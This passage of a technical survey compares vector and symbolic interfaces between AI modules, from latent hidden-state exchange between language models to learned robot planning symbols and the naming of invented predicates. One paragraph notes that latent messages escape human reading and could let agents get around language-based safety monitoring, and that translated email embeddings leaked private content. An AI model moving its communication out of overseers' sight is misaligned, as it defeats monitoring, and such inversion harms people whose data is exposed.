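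The receiver also has to be trained on relative representations from the start, so the planner's old rule about unit 1 would be useless. After that, engineers can swap senders without further training. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) combined image encoders and decoders from separate training runs, and the reconstruction error was up to a hundred times smaller with relative representations than with raw vectors. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) contrasts this with earlier work that "stitched" networks together by training a linear layer between them. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) learns the anchors as mixtures of samples instead of picking them at random, and tests them on an encoder that was not used to learn them.

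With relative representations, component 17 means "similarity to anchor 17" in every network. It therefore has a stable identity, much like an anonymous symbol, and an engineer can get an idea of what it responds to by looking at the anchor. But if anchor 17 is a picture of a box on a trolley, a high value may be due to the box, the trolley or the light.

### Translating without pairs

An engineer can match vectors from two networks even when no input went through both, if the two sets of vectors have a similar geometry. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) explains how VecMap, a program that aligns word vectors, does this for two languages. For each language, VecMap computes a table of the similarities between all pairs of words. If the two languages' vectors had exactly the same geometry, the tables would be identical apart from the order of their rows and columns.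 A word and its translation would then have the same set of similarities to other words. VecMap compares these sets to make a first rough matching, which it improves step by step.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea to embeddings of whole passages of text. Their method, vec2vec, gives each model an input adapter A and an output adapter B, with a common network T between them. The translation from model 1 to model 2 is

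F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))),

and F₂ goes the other way. The training procedure combines several requirements:

- Additional networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- A round trip through the other model, F₂(F₁(x)), should also return the original x.
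- The inner products between translated vectors should match those between the original ones.

The first three requirements are not enough in principle. A translator could swap the vectors for boxes and suitcases, swap them back on the return trip, and still produce a realistic collection of vectors. In tests on one pair of models with every requirement in place, the correct counterpart was nearest for 91% of passages. Removing either the inner-product requirement or the round-trip requirement reduced that share to zero.

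The method matches the two collections of vectors by their overall shape, so both have to come from similar material. It can work because real clouds of vectors have uneven clusters, whereas a perfectly round cloud would look the same after any rotation. Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per model from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, with no passage in both sets. On new passages from that collection, the translated vector was closest to its correct counterpart, among 8,192 candidates, in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Some of these pairs share the same type of base network and were nearly compatible without any translation, but the method also worked for the others.

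Results were worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the share ranged from 1% to 100%. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, reached 72% at best and failed completely with some models. The method also needs a lot of data. When one model's sample was cut from a million embeddings to 50,000, the share was still 81%, but with 10,000 it was only 1%. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. An engineer who can run even a few thousand pictures through both networks is therefore better off using the resulting pairs of vectors.

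### Language models that exchange hidden states

Language models usually communicate in text. To write a token (a word or part of a word), a model converts its last hidden state, the activation vector of its final layer, into a probability for each possible token and picks a token. The receiving model gets only the chosen tokens. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated that 64 tokens can carry at most about 1,100 bits. The hidden states behind those tokens consist of many thousands of numbers, though another model may not be able to use them.

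In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented Interlat, in which one model writes a plan and sends a second model the hidden states it computed while writing. A small trained adapter processes these vectors before they enter the receiver. The researchers also trained the receiver on correct solutions to the tasks. They rewarded it for responding differently to the message for its task than to one from another task, and for keeping its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan.

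The main test was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B models as sender and receiver, Interlat solved 70.5% of familiar kinds of task and 65.4% of unfamiliar ones. Sending the plan as text instead gave 64.3% and 62.4%. A single model trained on complete written plans was a stronger baseline, solving 67.1% and 64.9%, so Interlat's advantage over it on unfamiliar tasks was only half a percentage point. On a set of mathematics problems, the single model beat Interlat overall, by 38.4% to 36.9%, but did slightly worse on the hardest problems.

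Without the adapter, Interlat solved only about 4% of the household tasks. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the messages, success on familiar tasks fell to 57.9%, below the 62.1% that the receiver reached with no message. On unfamiliar tasks the rotation lowered success by less than two points, so the receiver may have relied less on the message there. A LLaMA model trained to receive Qwen's hidden states did about as well with them as with those of a sender from the LLaMA family.

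*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) transfers more of the sender's internal state. A transformer's key-value cache holds two kinds of vectors for every processed token at each network layer: keys, which determine which earlier tokens are relevant, and values, which carry their content. The adapter converts the sender's cache into one the receiver can use, with a separate small network for each group of keys or values in the receiver. First, both models process the same text, and the adapter learns to reproduce the receiver's own cache from the sender's. It is then trained further on how well the receiver answers questions with the converted cache. The anchor is the text that both models process, aligned position by position.

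The main experiments tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in all six sender-receiver pairings, on six benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge. The baselines were text messages and Cache-to-Cache, an earlier method that merges a projected version of the sender's cache with the receiver's own. When only the sender saw the question, the new method beat both baselines in 33 of 36 comparisons. But the text baseline looks weak in this setting, because a sender that copied out the question would have given the receiver everything it needed. When both models saw the question, text messages did better than the new method on the general knowledge benchmark and in five of six medical comparisons.

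The amount of the cache a receiver needs also depends on the information it already has. In a test with two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model, a receiver that had the question reached 88.3% accuracy on school mathematics with only 10 of the 288 groups of keys and values, against 91.7% with the full cache. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. Similarly, a motor module with its own camera might need only a hint from perception, while one without a camera would need a full description of the obstacle.

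Chen and colleagues acknowledge that every new pair of models requires a new adapter. They trained one from a Mistral model to the smallest Qwen3 model. When only the Mistral model saw the question, this adapter did better than text on the three benchmarks related to its training tasks and worse on the other three.

StateBridge, by Peng and colleagues, uses a formula instead of a trained adapter. It takes the last 64 hidden states of a message and the embeddings of the same 64 tokens, which are the vectors the model would normally receive as input. It centres both sets and whitens them, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then uses the Procrustes method to find the rotation that best aligns the two sets, and restores the scale and position of the token embeddings. Finally, it adjusts the length of each vector, moves it slightly towards the nearest real token embedding,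 and places the results in front of the receiver's prompt.

The researchers tested OLMo3-7B-Think and three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics, programming and question answering, with four copies of one model acting as planner, critic, refiner and judge. They compared StateBridge with a single model, agents exchanging text and a method that transfers the cache. StateBridge was best or tied for best in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task, and its average lead over the best baseline was 2.4 to 2.9 points. Some of the larger gains come from small tests. For example, a lead of 6.6 points on a mathematics competition amounts to two of 30 problems. All the agents in a run shared the same weights, so the rotation connected one model's output space to its own input space, and the experiments don't show that it can connect two different models.

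It is also unclear how much the vectors add to the tokens. In a space with thousands of dimensions, whitening makes 64 points almost equally far from one another, and any two such sets can be rotated onto each other. If StateBridge fits the map to a single message, the result may be close to the ordinary token embeddings. As evidence of additional content, Peng and colleagues report that the critic recovered the term "koilonychia" (spoon-shaped nails) from the last 16 hidden states of a medical plan, although the corresponding tokens did not contain it. But those tokens included "Plummer-Vinson", a syndrome for which koilonychia is a textbook sign, so the model could have supplied the word from its own knowledge.

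### Vectors and phrases in robots

Robot makers also use both kinds of interface between a slow module that interprets the scene and a fast one that moves the joints. In Helix, announced by Figure in 2025 for its humanoid robots, a vision-language model updates a vector seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network uses this vector and camera images to control the upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together, so they need no adapter. In Hi Robot (2025), by the company Physical Intelligence, the slow module sends a short command in words, such as an instruction to pick up a particular object. The company's π0.5, from the same year, uses one model for both jobs but still writes the next subtask as text before it generates the movements.

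A vector can include details that a command leaves out, such as the exact angle at which to approach a cup, and using vectors means nobody has to label the training data with subtasks. If the modules pass a written command instead, a technician can read what the robot was trying to do, and a user can correct it in the same language. Engineers can also replace the slow module with any model that writes similar commands. The two companies use different robots, tasks and data, so their demonstrations don't show which interface works better.

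### How many translations a system needs

If each of n models may send vectors to each of the others, there are n(n−1) directed connections, and each may need its own adapter. That makes six for the three Qwen3 models and 90 for ten models. With one shared vocabulary, each model needs a translation into it and another out of it, which makes 2n translations, or 20 for ten models. The two counts are equal at three models, and below that the shared vocabulary needs more translations than there would be adapters. Replacing one of ten models means rebuilding up to 18 adapters, or two translations if there is a shared vocabulary. A pipeline such as the parcel robot's, in which perception sends only to planning and planning only to motor control, needs only two adapters. If the adapters are rotations, each pair of models needs only one, because reversing it gives the adapter for the opposite direction.

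A common intermediate form reduces the number of translators needed, even if it doesn't consist of names. The design of vec2vec also needs only two adapters per model, plus the shared network in the middle. But Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two models at a time, so their experiments don't show that one learned space can serve ten models. That space would also have to stay fixed whenever somebody added an eleventh. The token `c_17` would reduce the number of translators as much as `obstacle` would, but people would later have more trouble working out what it meant. Language models learn to read and write text in ordinary training, which gives them their 2n translations, whereas the robot's engineers have to train the detector to produce its tokens.

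Passing vectors saves the sender from generating text and the receiver from processing it again. Chen and colleagues estimated that their method needed less computation than text in all six directions when both Qwen3 models saw the question. Du and colleagues trained a sender to compress its plan into eight vectors. This cut the time to produce a message from 9.2 to 0.2 seconds, and the system still scored 66.4% on familiar household tasks. However, caches take up more memory than text.

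Vectors also make a system harder to check. Du and colleagues point out that people can't read the messages directly, which complicates debugging and monitoring, and that agents might use them to get around safety measures designed for language. Their method also needs access to hidden states, which many commercial models don't provide. Vectors don't protect confidential content either. Jha and colleagues translated email embeddings from a model they treated as unknown into the space of a known one and reconstructed rough versions of the texts. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that up to 80% of 50 sampled reconstructions revealed information from the original emails.

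In the parcel robot, the perception module does better to send the planner a named token, because the planner works by rules. The motor network gains more from a vector, since braking depends on distance and softness, which the word "obstacle" leaves out. The perception module could send both. But if the robot then stopped in an empty corridor, it might not be possible to tell why from the token in the log, because the motor network could have braked in response to the vector.

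## Making symbols from skills and sensor data

Engineers who train a detector for the planner's tokens have to decide in advance which categories the planner will need. A system can also derive tokens from its own experience, by sorting continuous sensor data into classes and labelling each class. These tokens are grounded in Harnad's sense from the start, because each one comes with a test on the sensor data, but most have no descriptive name.

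### Rules from successful actions

CLARION, a cognitive architecture by Ron Sun and colleagues, learns skills first and rules afterwards. Most models of skill learning at the time assumed instead that a learner begins with explicit knowledge and turns it into a skill through practice. *Bottom-up Skill Learning in Reactive Sequential Decision Tasks* (Sun, Peterson and Merrill, 1996) cites experiments in which people became skilled without starting from any explicit knowledge.

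The architecture has two levels. The bottom level is a neural network that estimates Q(x, a), the total reward the system can expect after taking action a in state x, with later rewards counting for less. The top level contains explicit rules that link a condition to an action. In one version, the system adds each action's weighted scores from both levels and then picks an action at random, favouring those with higher sums.

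After each action, the system receives a reward r, observes the new state y and computes

r + γ max_b Q(y, b) − Q(x, a),

where γ is the discount on later rewards and b ranges over the actions available in y. The result shows how much better the step turned out than the network had estimated, and the network uses it to correct Q. In the version that Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998) described in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, it also determines when to create a rule. If the result exceeds a threshold and no existing rule covers the step, the system adds a rule whose condition lists the exact sensor values in x.

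Suppose the parcel robot brakes when the distance ahead is "near" and its speed is "fast", and this works better than expected. The new rule is "if the distance is near and the speed is fast, brake", which covers only that situation. The system then considers conditions that differ by one value, such as "near or medium" for the distance. For each condition it counts how often the action succeeded (P) and failed (N) while the condition held. It compares two conditions A and B by computing

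log₂ [(P_A + 1)/(P_A + N_A + 2)] − log₂ [(P_B + 1)/(P_B + N_B + 2)].

The added 1 and 2 prevent a condition with a single lucky success from getting a perfect score. If braking worked in 8 of 9 cases under the rule and in 10 of 20 cases overall, the fractions are 9/11 and 11/22, and the difference between their base-2 logarithms is about 0.71. When this difference is above one threshold and a wider condition scores better, the system expands the rule. When it is below a second threshold and a narrower condition scores better, the system shrinks the rule. It deletes a rule that has become too narrow to match any input.

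In the 1996 experiments, a simulated agent had to find its way through a maze, sensing only whether a wall, an opening or the goal was to its left, in front of it and to its right. The network alone made about 15,350 moves in its first 60 attempts. Eight versions with rules each made fewer than half as many, and ended with six to nine rules on average. Extracting rules therefore helped a lot, but revising them didn't clearly help. In three of four comparisons, the version that expanded and shrank its rules made more moves than the one that left them alone. A rule that exactly copies a successful situation may be good enough in a small maze where the same situations keep recurring.

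The 1998 study compared CLARION with people who steered a simulated submarine through a minefield. The model and the people improved with practice along similar curves, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.91. People did better when they explained their thinking in some of the episodes, but those who had to do so in 15 of 25 episodes succeeded only about 10% of the time, compared with 33% for those who explained less. Sun and colleagues reproduced both effects mainly by making it easier for the model to create rules. Because they chose how to adjust the model for each condition, the match only modestly supports their theory.

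They also expected explicit rules to help an agent communicate what it had learned to other agents. A rule is easier to pass on than a network's weights, but CLARION builds the conditions of its rules from sensor categories that its designers supplied. For example, it can discover that "near or medium, and fast" is a useful class for braking, using the designers' definitions of "near", "medium" and "fast".

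### Symbols defined by what skills need

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, start with a robot that already has a set of skills and work out which symbols a planner needs to combine them. A low-level state s is a list of numbers, such as sensor readings and joint angles, and S is the set of all such states. A symbol is the name of a test τ that the robot can run on any state, and of the set of states that pass it:

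Z = {s ∈ S | τ(s) = true}.

The symbol `AtTable13` names a test for being close enough to a particular table. Logical operations on symbols correspond to operations on the sets of states they name, so "A and B" names the states in both sets.

Each skill o has a set I_o of states from which the robot can start it. Image(Z, o) is the set of all states in which the robot might end up if it starts the skill somewhere in Z. To check a plan consisting of the skills o₁, o₂, ..., oₙ, the planner sets Z₀ = Z and computes

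Z_j = Image(Z_{j−1}, o_j)

for each step. The plan is feasible if and only if Z_{j−1} ⊆ I_{o_j} at every step, which means that every state the robot might be in is one from which it can start the next skill.

Suppose the parcel robot's skill "approach door" ends 0.8 to 1.1 metres from the door, and "open door" can start from 0.7 to 1.2 metres. The first range lies inside the second, so the sequence always works. Instead of the distances, the planner can use a token such as `symbol1` for the range in which "approach door" ends, along with a rule that "open door" is possible whenever `symbol1` is true. Now suppose new wheels make "approach door" end anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3 metres away. The robot might stop at 1.25 metres, where it can't start "open door", so the plan no longer counts as feasible, even though the two ranges still overlap and the sequence would often work.

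Konidaris and colleagues proved that a planner can judge whether any plan is feasible if it can represent the starting set of every skill and compute images. These abilities are also necessary, because any other correct test has to express the same thing. The theorem takes the skills as given and counts a plan as feasible only if it is certain to be executable. The framework also assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant about its current state. Computing images can be arbitrarily hard. For example, if a skill sent every starting state to its own arbitrary end state, the planner would need an infinite list of start and end states.

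Many robot skills are simpler because they end in much the same place wherever they start. The planner can replace all the images of such a skill with a single effect set, which contains every state in which the skill can end. The strong form of this assumption requires the image to equal the effect set for every start. The weak form requires only that the replacement never changes the planner's conclusion about whether another skill can follow.

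For instance, the robot might stop 0.8 to 0.9 metres from the door when it comes from the left, and 1.0 to 1.1 metres when it comes from the right. The strong assumption is false, but the weak one holds as long as "open door" is the only skill that can follow. If engineers add "press bell", which works from 0.95 to 1.2 metres, the weak assumption fails too. The robot can always press the bell after coming from the right, but the combined range of 0.8 to 1.1 metres isn't inside the range where "press bell" works. Splitting "approach door" into two skills, one for each side, solves the problem.

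Some skills change only part of the state. Picking up a parcel, for example, doesn't move the door. For these skills, the researchers assume that

Image(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Remainder(X, o),

where the remainder keeps what the robot knew about the variables that the skill leaves alone and drops the rest. From the starting sets, the effect sets and the lists of changed variables, an algorithm then writes a complete description in PDDL, the standard input language for planning programs. Under the strong assumption, the description always predicts exactly the set of states the robot could be in. Under the weak one, it may get the set wrong but still correctly predicts which skills can run. In the worst case, the description is exponentially larger than the number of skills.

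The researchers first applied the algorithm to a simulated playroom with 20 skills and 33 sensor features. It produced 20 symbols, and a standard planner used them to find a 13-step plan in about 3 milliseconds. A simple planner that worked with the sets themselves took about 3 seconds. However, the researchers had written these sets by hand. Sets learned from examples were unsuitable, because even a small error can make the planner reject a plan that works. In the playroom, one skill ends in exactly the range from which another can start. If the learned end range is slightly too wide or the learned start range is slightly too narrow, the planner rejects any plan that uses the second skill right after the first.

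They therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. A symbol can name a probability distribution over states, and the test for starting a skill gives a probability instead of yes or no. Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives the chance that the robot can complete the plan. If the parcel robot's stopping distances are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.3 metres, 80% of them fall within the range for "open door", so the planner can assign the sequence an 80% chance of success instead of rejecting it.

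With this version, an agent learned a computer game from 4,000 skill executions. A planner then took less than a fifth of a second to find a 42-step plan that solved the game. The agent had also learned many rules for positions the player can't reach, such as inside a block of concrete, because no example had shown that the skills don't work there.

Konidaris and colleagues then tested the method on a real two-armed robot that had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. They supplied the skills and put visual markers on the handles and other objects. The robot learned from 167 skill executions when it could use each skill and what the skill changed. A bright light in the cupboard kept the camera from detecting the markers inside, and the open cupboard door blocked the light switch. The planner had the robot turn off the light before opening the cupboard, although nobody had programmed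 these dependencies into it. It found each of the two test plans in at most 5 milliseconds. The researchers called the demonstration very limited, with few skills and an environment engineered for simplicity.

The robot's symbols had labels such as `symbol0` and `symbol6`. To find out what they stood for, the researchers drew samples from each distribution and turned them into pictures. The pictures for `symbol0` showed the robot in front of the cooler, and those for `symbol6` showed the switch in the up position. The researchers needed these interpretations to write goals for the planner, and added comments such as "Cupboard closed" next to the symbols in its input file.

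These symbols are easy to misname. The pictures show that `symbol11` means there is no bottle in the cooler, so `cooler_empty` is an accurate name. But the rule for picking up the bottle from the cupboard requires `symbol11`, and an engineer who reads only this rule might call it `bottle_in_cupboard`. The rule works because the single bottle can only be in the cooler, the cupboard or the gripper, and a separate symbol shows that the gripper is empty. If a person took the bottle home, `symbol11` would still be true even though the bottle was not in the cupboard.

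The learned rules also contained errors. Compressing the camera data distorted one observation, so the switch seemed to have moved while the robot was driving. The robot's model therefore included a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard turns off the light. More readable symbol names would make this error easier to notice but would not correct it.

These symbols are stable only while the skills stay the same. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) stressed that adding new high-level skills must result in a new representation. He used this to build hierarchies by having an agent derive symbols from its skills, learn more abstract skills in terms of those symbols, and then derive new symbols from the new skills. New motor skills could therefore change the vocabulary of the parcel robot's planner even if the camera and the perception network stay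 the same. *Learning Portable Representations* also criticises the 2018 framework because its symbols are tied to the task in which the agent learned them.

A robot that has no skills yet can learn symbols first. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) derives predicates from raw demonstrations of a task, uses the predicates to divide the task into simpler parts, and trains a neural skill for each part. A planner then combines the skills.

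### Binary codes from images

Latplan learns symbols from images without predefined skills. Asai and Fukunaga presented an early version in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2017), and Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) extended it in a longer paper with the same title. Latplan trains on unlabelled pairs of images that show an environment before and after a permitted move. In a sliding puzzle made from a photograph, for example, one tile is in a different place in the second image.

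An autoencoder compresses each image into a list of zeros and ones and rebuilds the image from the list. Each position in the list becomes a proposition that is either true or false. One of the PDDL descriptions that Latplan generated has 200 propositions, named `z0` to `z199`. Another part of the network sorts the changes between the first and second images into groups, and each group becomes an action. In this description, the action `a1` requires `z36` to be true and `z16` to be false, among other conditions, and its effects include making `z60` true and `z87` false.

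A user then supplies one image of the starting state and one of the goal. Latplan encodes both, and an ordinary planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the first code to the second. The decoder turns the codes in the plan back into images so the user can see each step. In one example, Latplan found the shortest solution, 14 moves long, to a puzzle with 15 tiles. The researchers also tested it on stacked blocks, a box-pushing game and puzzles with lights.

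The 2017 paper acknowledges that the meaning of a state in such a plan may not be clear to a person. The decoded images help, but they show what all 200 propositions mean together. They don't show what `z36` means by itself, and that proposition may not correspond to anything a person would describe in a few words.

The symbols can also be unstable. If noise in the image or encoder changes one bit, the same arrangement of tiles gets a different code, and the planner treats it as a different state. The planner may then fail to recognise the goal or be unable to use an action that depends on the changed bit. Asai and colleagues call this the Symbol Stability Problem.

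Bits that the decoder doesn't need are especially likely to change. During training, the autoencoder has to rebuild the image while keeping each bit's probability of being 1 close to a default value, called the prior, which is usually 0.5. If a bit makes no difference to the image, nothing pulls its probability away from 0.5, so a little noise can move it from 0.49 to 0.51, which changes the rounded bit from 0 to 1. Asai and colleagues instead use a prior of 0.1. Unneeded bits then settle near 0.1, and noise that raises one to 0.12 still leaves it at 0 after rounding. Bits that carry information about the image can still flip if the noise is strong enough.

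A lower prior also doesn't keep a bit's meaning the same across training runs. The bits are ordered arbitrarily, like the units in any network layer, so `z36` in one run may be `z112` in another. The planner's description is therefore valid only for the encoder that produced it, which is a practical problem because Latplan has to be retrained when new objects appear. Latplan also requires a full view of the environment, training examples from all parts of it, and a single complete goal state, so a user can't ask for "any state in which the box is on the shelf".

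Latplan's symbols represent what helps to rebuild an image, while those of Konidaris and colleagues represent what matters for using the skills. In the parcel robot's corridor, a large poster might take up several of Latplan's bits, but a small light switch might get none because it covers so few pixels. Symbols based on skills would include the switch if the robot had a skill for using it, and would leave out the poster.

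### Predicates proposed by a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can generate predicates that already have meaningful names. Given pictures of the parcel robot at work, it might output `open(door)` or `holding(robot, parcel)`. Predicates apply to objects, so a rule about opening doors also covers doors the robot has never encountered. Latplan and the 2018 method of Konidaris and colleagues produce only propositions without objects, so they need a separate symbol for each door.

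*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) combines program code with questions to a vision-language model. The system invents predicates as it gathers experience and learns how actions change them. The researchers compared it in five simulated robot environments with hierarchical reinforcement learning, a vision-language model that plans directly, and a method that invents purely symbolic predicates. They report that it learned from less experience, coped better with unfamiliar tasks and was easier to interpret. Because the environments were simulated, it is unclear how well the system would work with real cameras.

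A vision-language model can propose many predicates that are accurate but useless for planning, so the system has to choose among them. *ExoPredicator* (2025) gives the model Gemini 2.5 Pro a record of what happened in the environment and asks it for a small set of essential predicates, excluding combinations formed with "and", "or" or "not". The system then looks for the subset with the best planning score. A subset scores higher if it leads the planner to plans that resemble successful demonstrations, and if the planner needs less computation to find them.

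Suppose a demonstration shows the parcel robot opening a door and driving through, and the candidate predicates are `open(door)` and `made_of_glass(door)`. Without `open(door)`, the planner produces a plan to drive straight at the door without opening it. Adding this predicate makes the plan match the demonstration. Adding `made_of_glass(door)` doesn't improve the plan and may increase the computation, so the system leaves it out. A later task involving fragile doors may need that predicate, so *ExoPredicator* keeps the whole set of candidates available in later rounds of learning.

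The robot must also work out which predicates are true before it can plan. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) distinguishes feature-based predicates, which use a list of objects and their properties, from visual predicates, which use images. A feature-based predicate could test whether a door is within 1.2 metres, and a visual one could test whether it looks damaged. The system evaluates all the predicates it has been given to form the starting state, then uses a PDDL planner to find a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

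Small error rates add up in this step. If a system evaluates 20 predicates with 98% accuracy each, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole starting state right only about 67% of the time. Some errors won't affect the plan, but a robot that mistakes a closed door for an open one will try to drive through it. *ExoPredicator* provides little experimental evidence about this risk because it simplifies perception to focus on learning the rules.

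The planning score also doesn't measure whether a predicate's name is accurate. Suppose the model proposes `unlocked(door)` but answers "yes" whenever a lamp above the door is green. If the lamp always matched the lock during the demonstrations, this predicate would score as well as one that really detected the lock. If the lamp later malfunctioned and turned green while the door was locked, the planner would send the robot to a locked door.

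## Naming the functions and predicates a learner invents

A neural network evaluates a predicate like `unlocked(door)` by answering a question, so it is hard to check whether the predicate detects locks or lamps. Other learning programs invent concepts with exact definitions, written as rules or program code, and give them labels like `inv1` or `fn_42`. Renaming such a concept throughout a program doesn't change what the program computes, so if people or language models then use the concept better or worse, the name must be the reason.

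### Predicate invention

Inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples and background facts. Suppose a learner knows who is whose mother and father, and has to define "grandparent". With only these two relations it needs four rules, one each for the mother's mother, the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. Predicate invention allows it to introduce a relation that nobody supplied. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, give the resulting program, which has three rules:

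- grandparent(A,B) if inv(A,C) and inv(C,B)
- inv(A,B) if mother(A,B)
- inv(A,B) if father(A,B)

The invented relation turns out to mean "parent". It saves only one rule here, but it would cut a definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three. Finding a useful predicate is difficult because the learner has to decide whether it needs one and how many objects the predicate should relate. One system, POPPI, proposes a set of rules, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to rule out other sets.

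Another run of the learner may use `inv` for "sibling", so the label keeps its meaning only while the program stays the same. Anyone who wants to reuse the relation to define "uncle" has to read its definition first, which takes a few seconds here but much longer in a program with dozens of invented predicates that build on one another.

### LILO: a library with and without names

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, measured how much names help a language model use invented functions. Their system solves programming tasks and collects reusable functions in a library. It repeats three steps:

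1. **Search.** Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, receives the library, some solved tasks and a description of a new task. It writes candidate programs, and the system keeps those that work. The complete version of LILO also tries out combinations of functions systematically.
2. **Compression.** A program called Stitch looks for fragments that recur in the solutions and turns them into functions.
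3. **Documentation.** GPT-3.5 receives each new function with up to ten examples of its use, and writes a name and a short description.

Stitch chooses the function f that minimises

|f| + Σ |π rewritten with f|,

which is the length of the function plus the total length of all solutions π after they use it. In a set of word-editing tasks, for example, the solutions often contained the expression (or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u')))). If we count each "or" and each letter as one symbol, this expression has nine symbols and takes up 90 in ten solutions. As a function it takes up nine symbols for the definition and one for each use, or 19 in total. Stitch labelled the function `fn_42`, and GPT-3.5 renamed it `vowel_regex`. A consonant then became "not `vowel_regex`", and a later function received the name `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

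The numbers in Stitch's labels can also change from round to round, because LILO rebuilds its library from the basic functions each time. A function that replaces a word's first letter with two strings is `fn_51` in one published prompt and `fn_44` in the final library.

The researchers tested the system on editing words (REGEX, 500 test tasks), answering questions about simple scenes (CLEVR, 103) and drawing shapes with a moving pen (LOGO, 111). To study the library's effect on Codex, they switched off the systematic search. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

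| | REGEX | CLEVR | LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 76.13 (12.04) | 88.67 (1.48) | 32.13 (8.07) |
| Anonymous functions | 53.20 (5.38) | 85.76 (9.72) | 21.02 (20.88) |
| Named functions | 62.93 (1.50) | 88.03 (8.26) | 21.02 (9.46) |

Codex did worse with anonymous functions than with no library in all three domains. Naming the functions recovered 9.73 of the 22.93 points lost on REGEX, 2.27 of the 2.91 lost on CLEVR, and none of the 11.11 lost on LOGO. The paper's text gives the loss on REGEX as 30.60 points, but this is the difference between the best runs (90.00 and 59.40), while its figures for the other two domains compare averages. Comparing the best runs on LOGO would even make names look harmful, since the best run scored 45.05% with anonymous functions and 30.63% with named ones. With only three runs and such a large spread, only the differences on REGEX are clear.

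Even on REGEX, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because each named function also came with a description. Good names also might not recover the whole loss, because the library functions weren't in Codex's training data. Stitch rewrites the solved tasks that Codex receives as examples to include these functions, whereas without a library the examples use only the basic functions.

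The complete system, with systematic search, solved 77.07% of the tasks on REGEX, 96.76% on CLEVR and 48.95% on LOGO. Codex with the same search but no library solved 76.60%, 96.44% and 37.84%. The library seems to have helped mainly on LOGO. But Grand and colleagues didn't test the complete system with anonymous functions, so we don't know how much of this advantage came from the names.

They attribute the lack of improvement on LOGO to errors in the documentation. GPT-3.5 named two polygon-drawing functions for moving and rotating in a loop, which describes how the functions work but not what they draw. It also documented the functions one after another, and sometimes repeated a statement that was true of an earlier function but false of the current one. For example, it described a length as doubling when the length stayed constant.

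### Language models as namers and judges

Gentili and colleagues studied naming without measuring whether the names help anyone solve tasks. They replaced known predicate names with placeholders and tried to recover the names in three steps. First, seven language models each suggested a name for every placeholder three times. Each model then chose the best of its own suggestions. Finally, four of the models scored all the chosen names, giving 1 for a precise name, 0.5 for one that was correct but too general, and 0 for a wrong one. For most of the test programs, 14 people also scored the names.

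GPT-4o and o3-mini each named all five family relations and 15 of 16 arithmetic predicates correctly. Command R+ correctly named five relations and 12 predicates, and Gemini 1.5 Flash four and 14. The three smaller models were much less reliable, and one rewrote the arithmetic rules instead of naming anything.

Both GPT models missed the predicate for "is a divisor of". GPT-4o suggested `is_divisible`, which reverses the relation, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but is not divisible by 12. The researchers also rejected o3-mini's suggestion, `divides`, although "3 divides 12" normally means the same as "3 is a divisor of 12".

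Naming was harder when the program used a predicate without defining it. One rule computes the least common multiple of two numbers by applying an unnamed predicate, G, to them and then another, H, to the result and the numbers' greatest common divisor. For 4 and 6, G gives 24, the greatest common divisor is 2, and H gives 12. So G is multiplication and H is division, but only the two GPT models identified them.

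The models acting as judges then gave a higher score to `findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate` (0.625) than to `multiply` (0.5). The human judges preferred `multiply`, giving it an average of 0.75 and the longer name 0.32. The longer name describes what G contributes to this rule, but a programmer who needed multiplication elsewhere would not look for it under that name.

People were lenient in other cases. When the predicate meant "parent", four of the 14 people gave the name `ancestor` full marks and another four gave it half marks. Every parent is an ancestor, but a reader who finds "grandparent" defined as an ancestor of an ancestor would conclude that great-grandparents count as grandparents too.

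The researchers also masked the names of 24 predicates that describe molecular structure in a chemistry dataset. GPT-4o suggested `methyl_group_structure` for `methyl`, and `fused_aromatic_tricycles_non_overlapping` for `anthracene`, a molecule with three fused rings. Gentili and colleagues first say it is difficult to tell whether such names are meaningful, and later call the test unsuccessful. No chemist scored the names. The test was unusually hard because masking nearly all the names left the models with little context.

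The high scores on family relations and arithmetic may be inflated because these are standard textbook examples. The models have probably seen the grandparent rule with `parent` in it many times, as the researchers acknowledge. The names that remain in a program also make the missing one easier to guess. If `grandparent` is defined by applying the same unknown relation twice, few names other than `parent` would fit.

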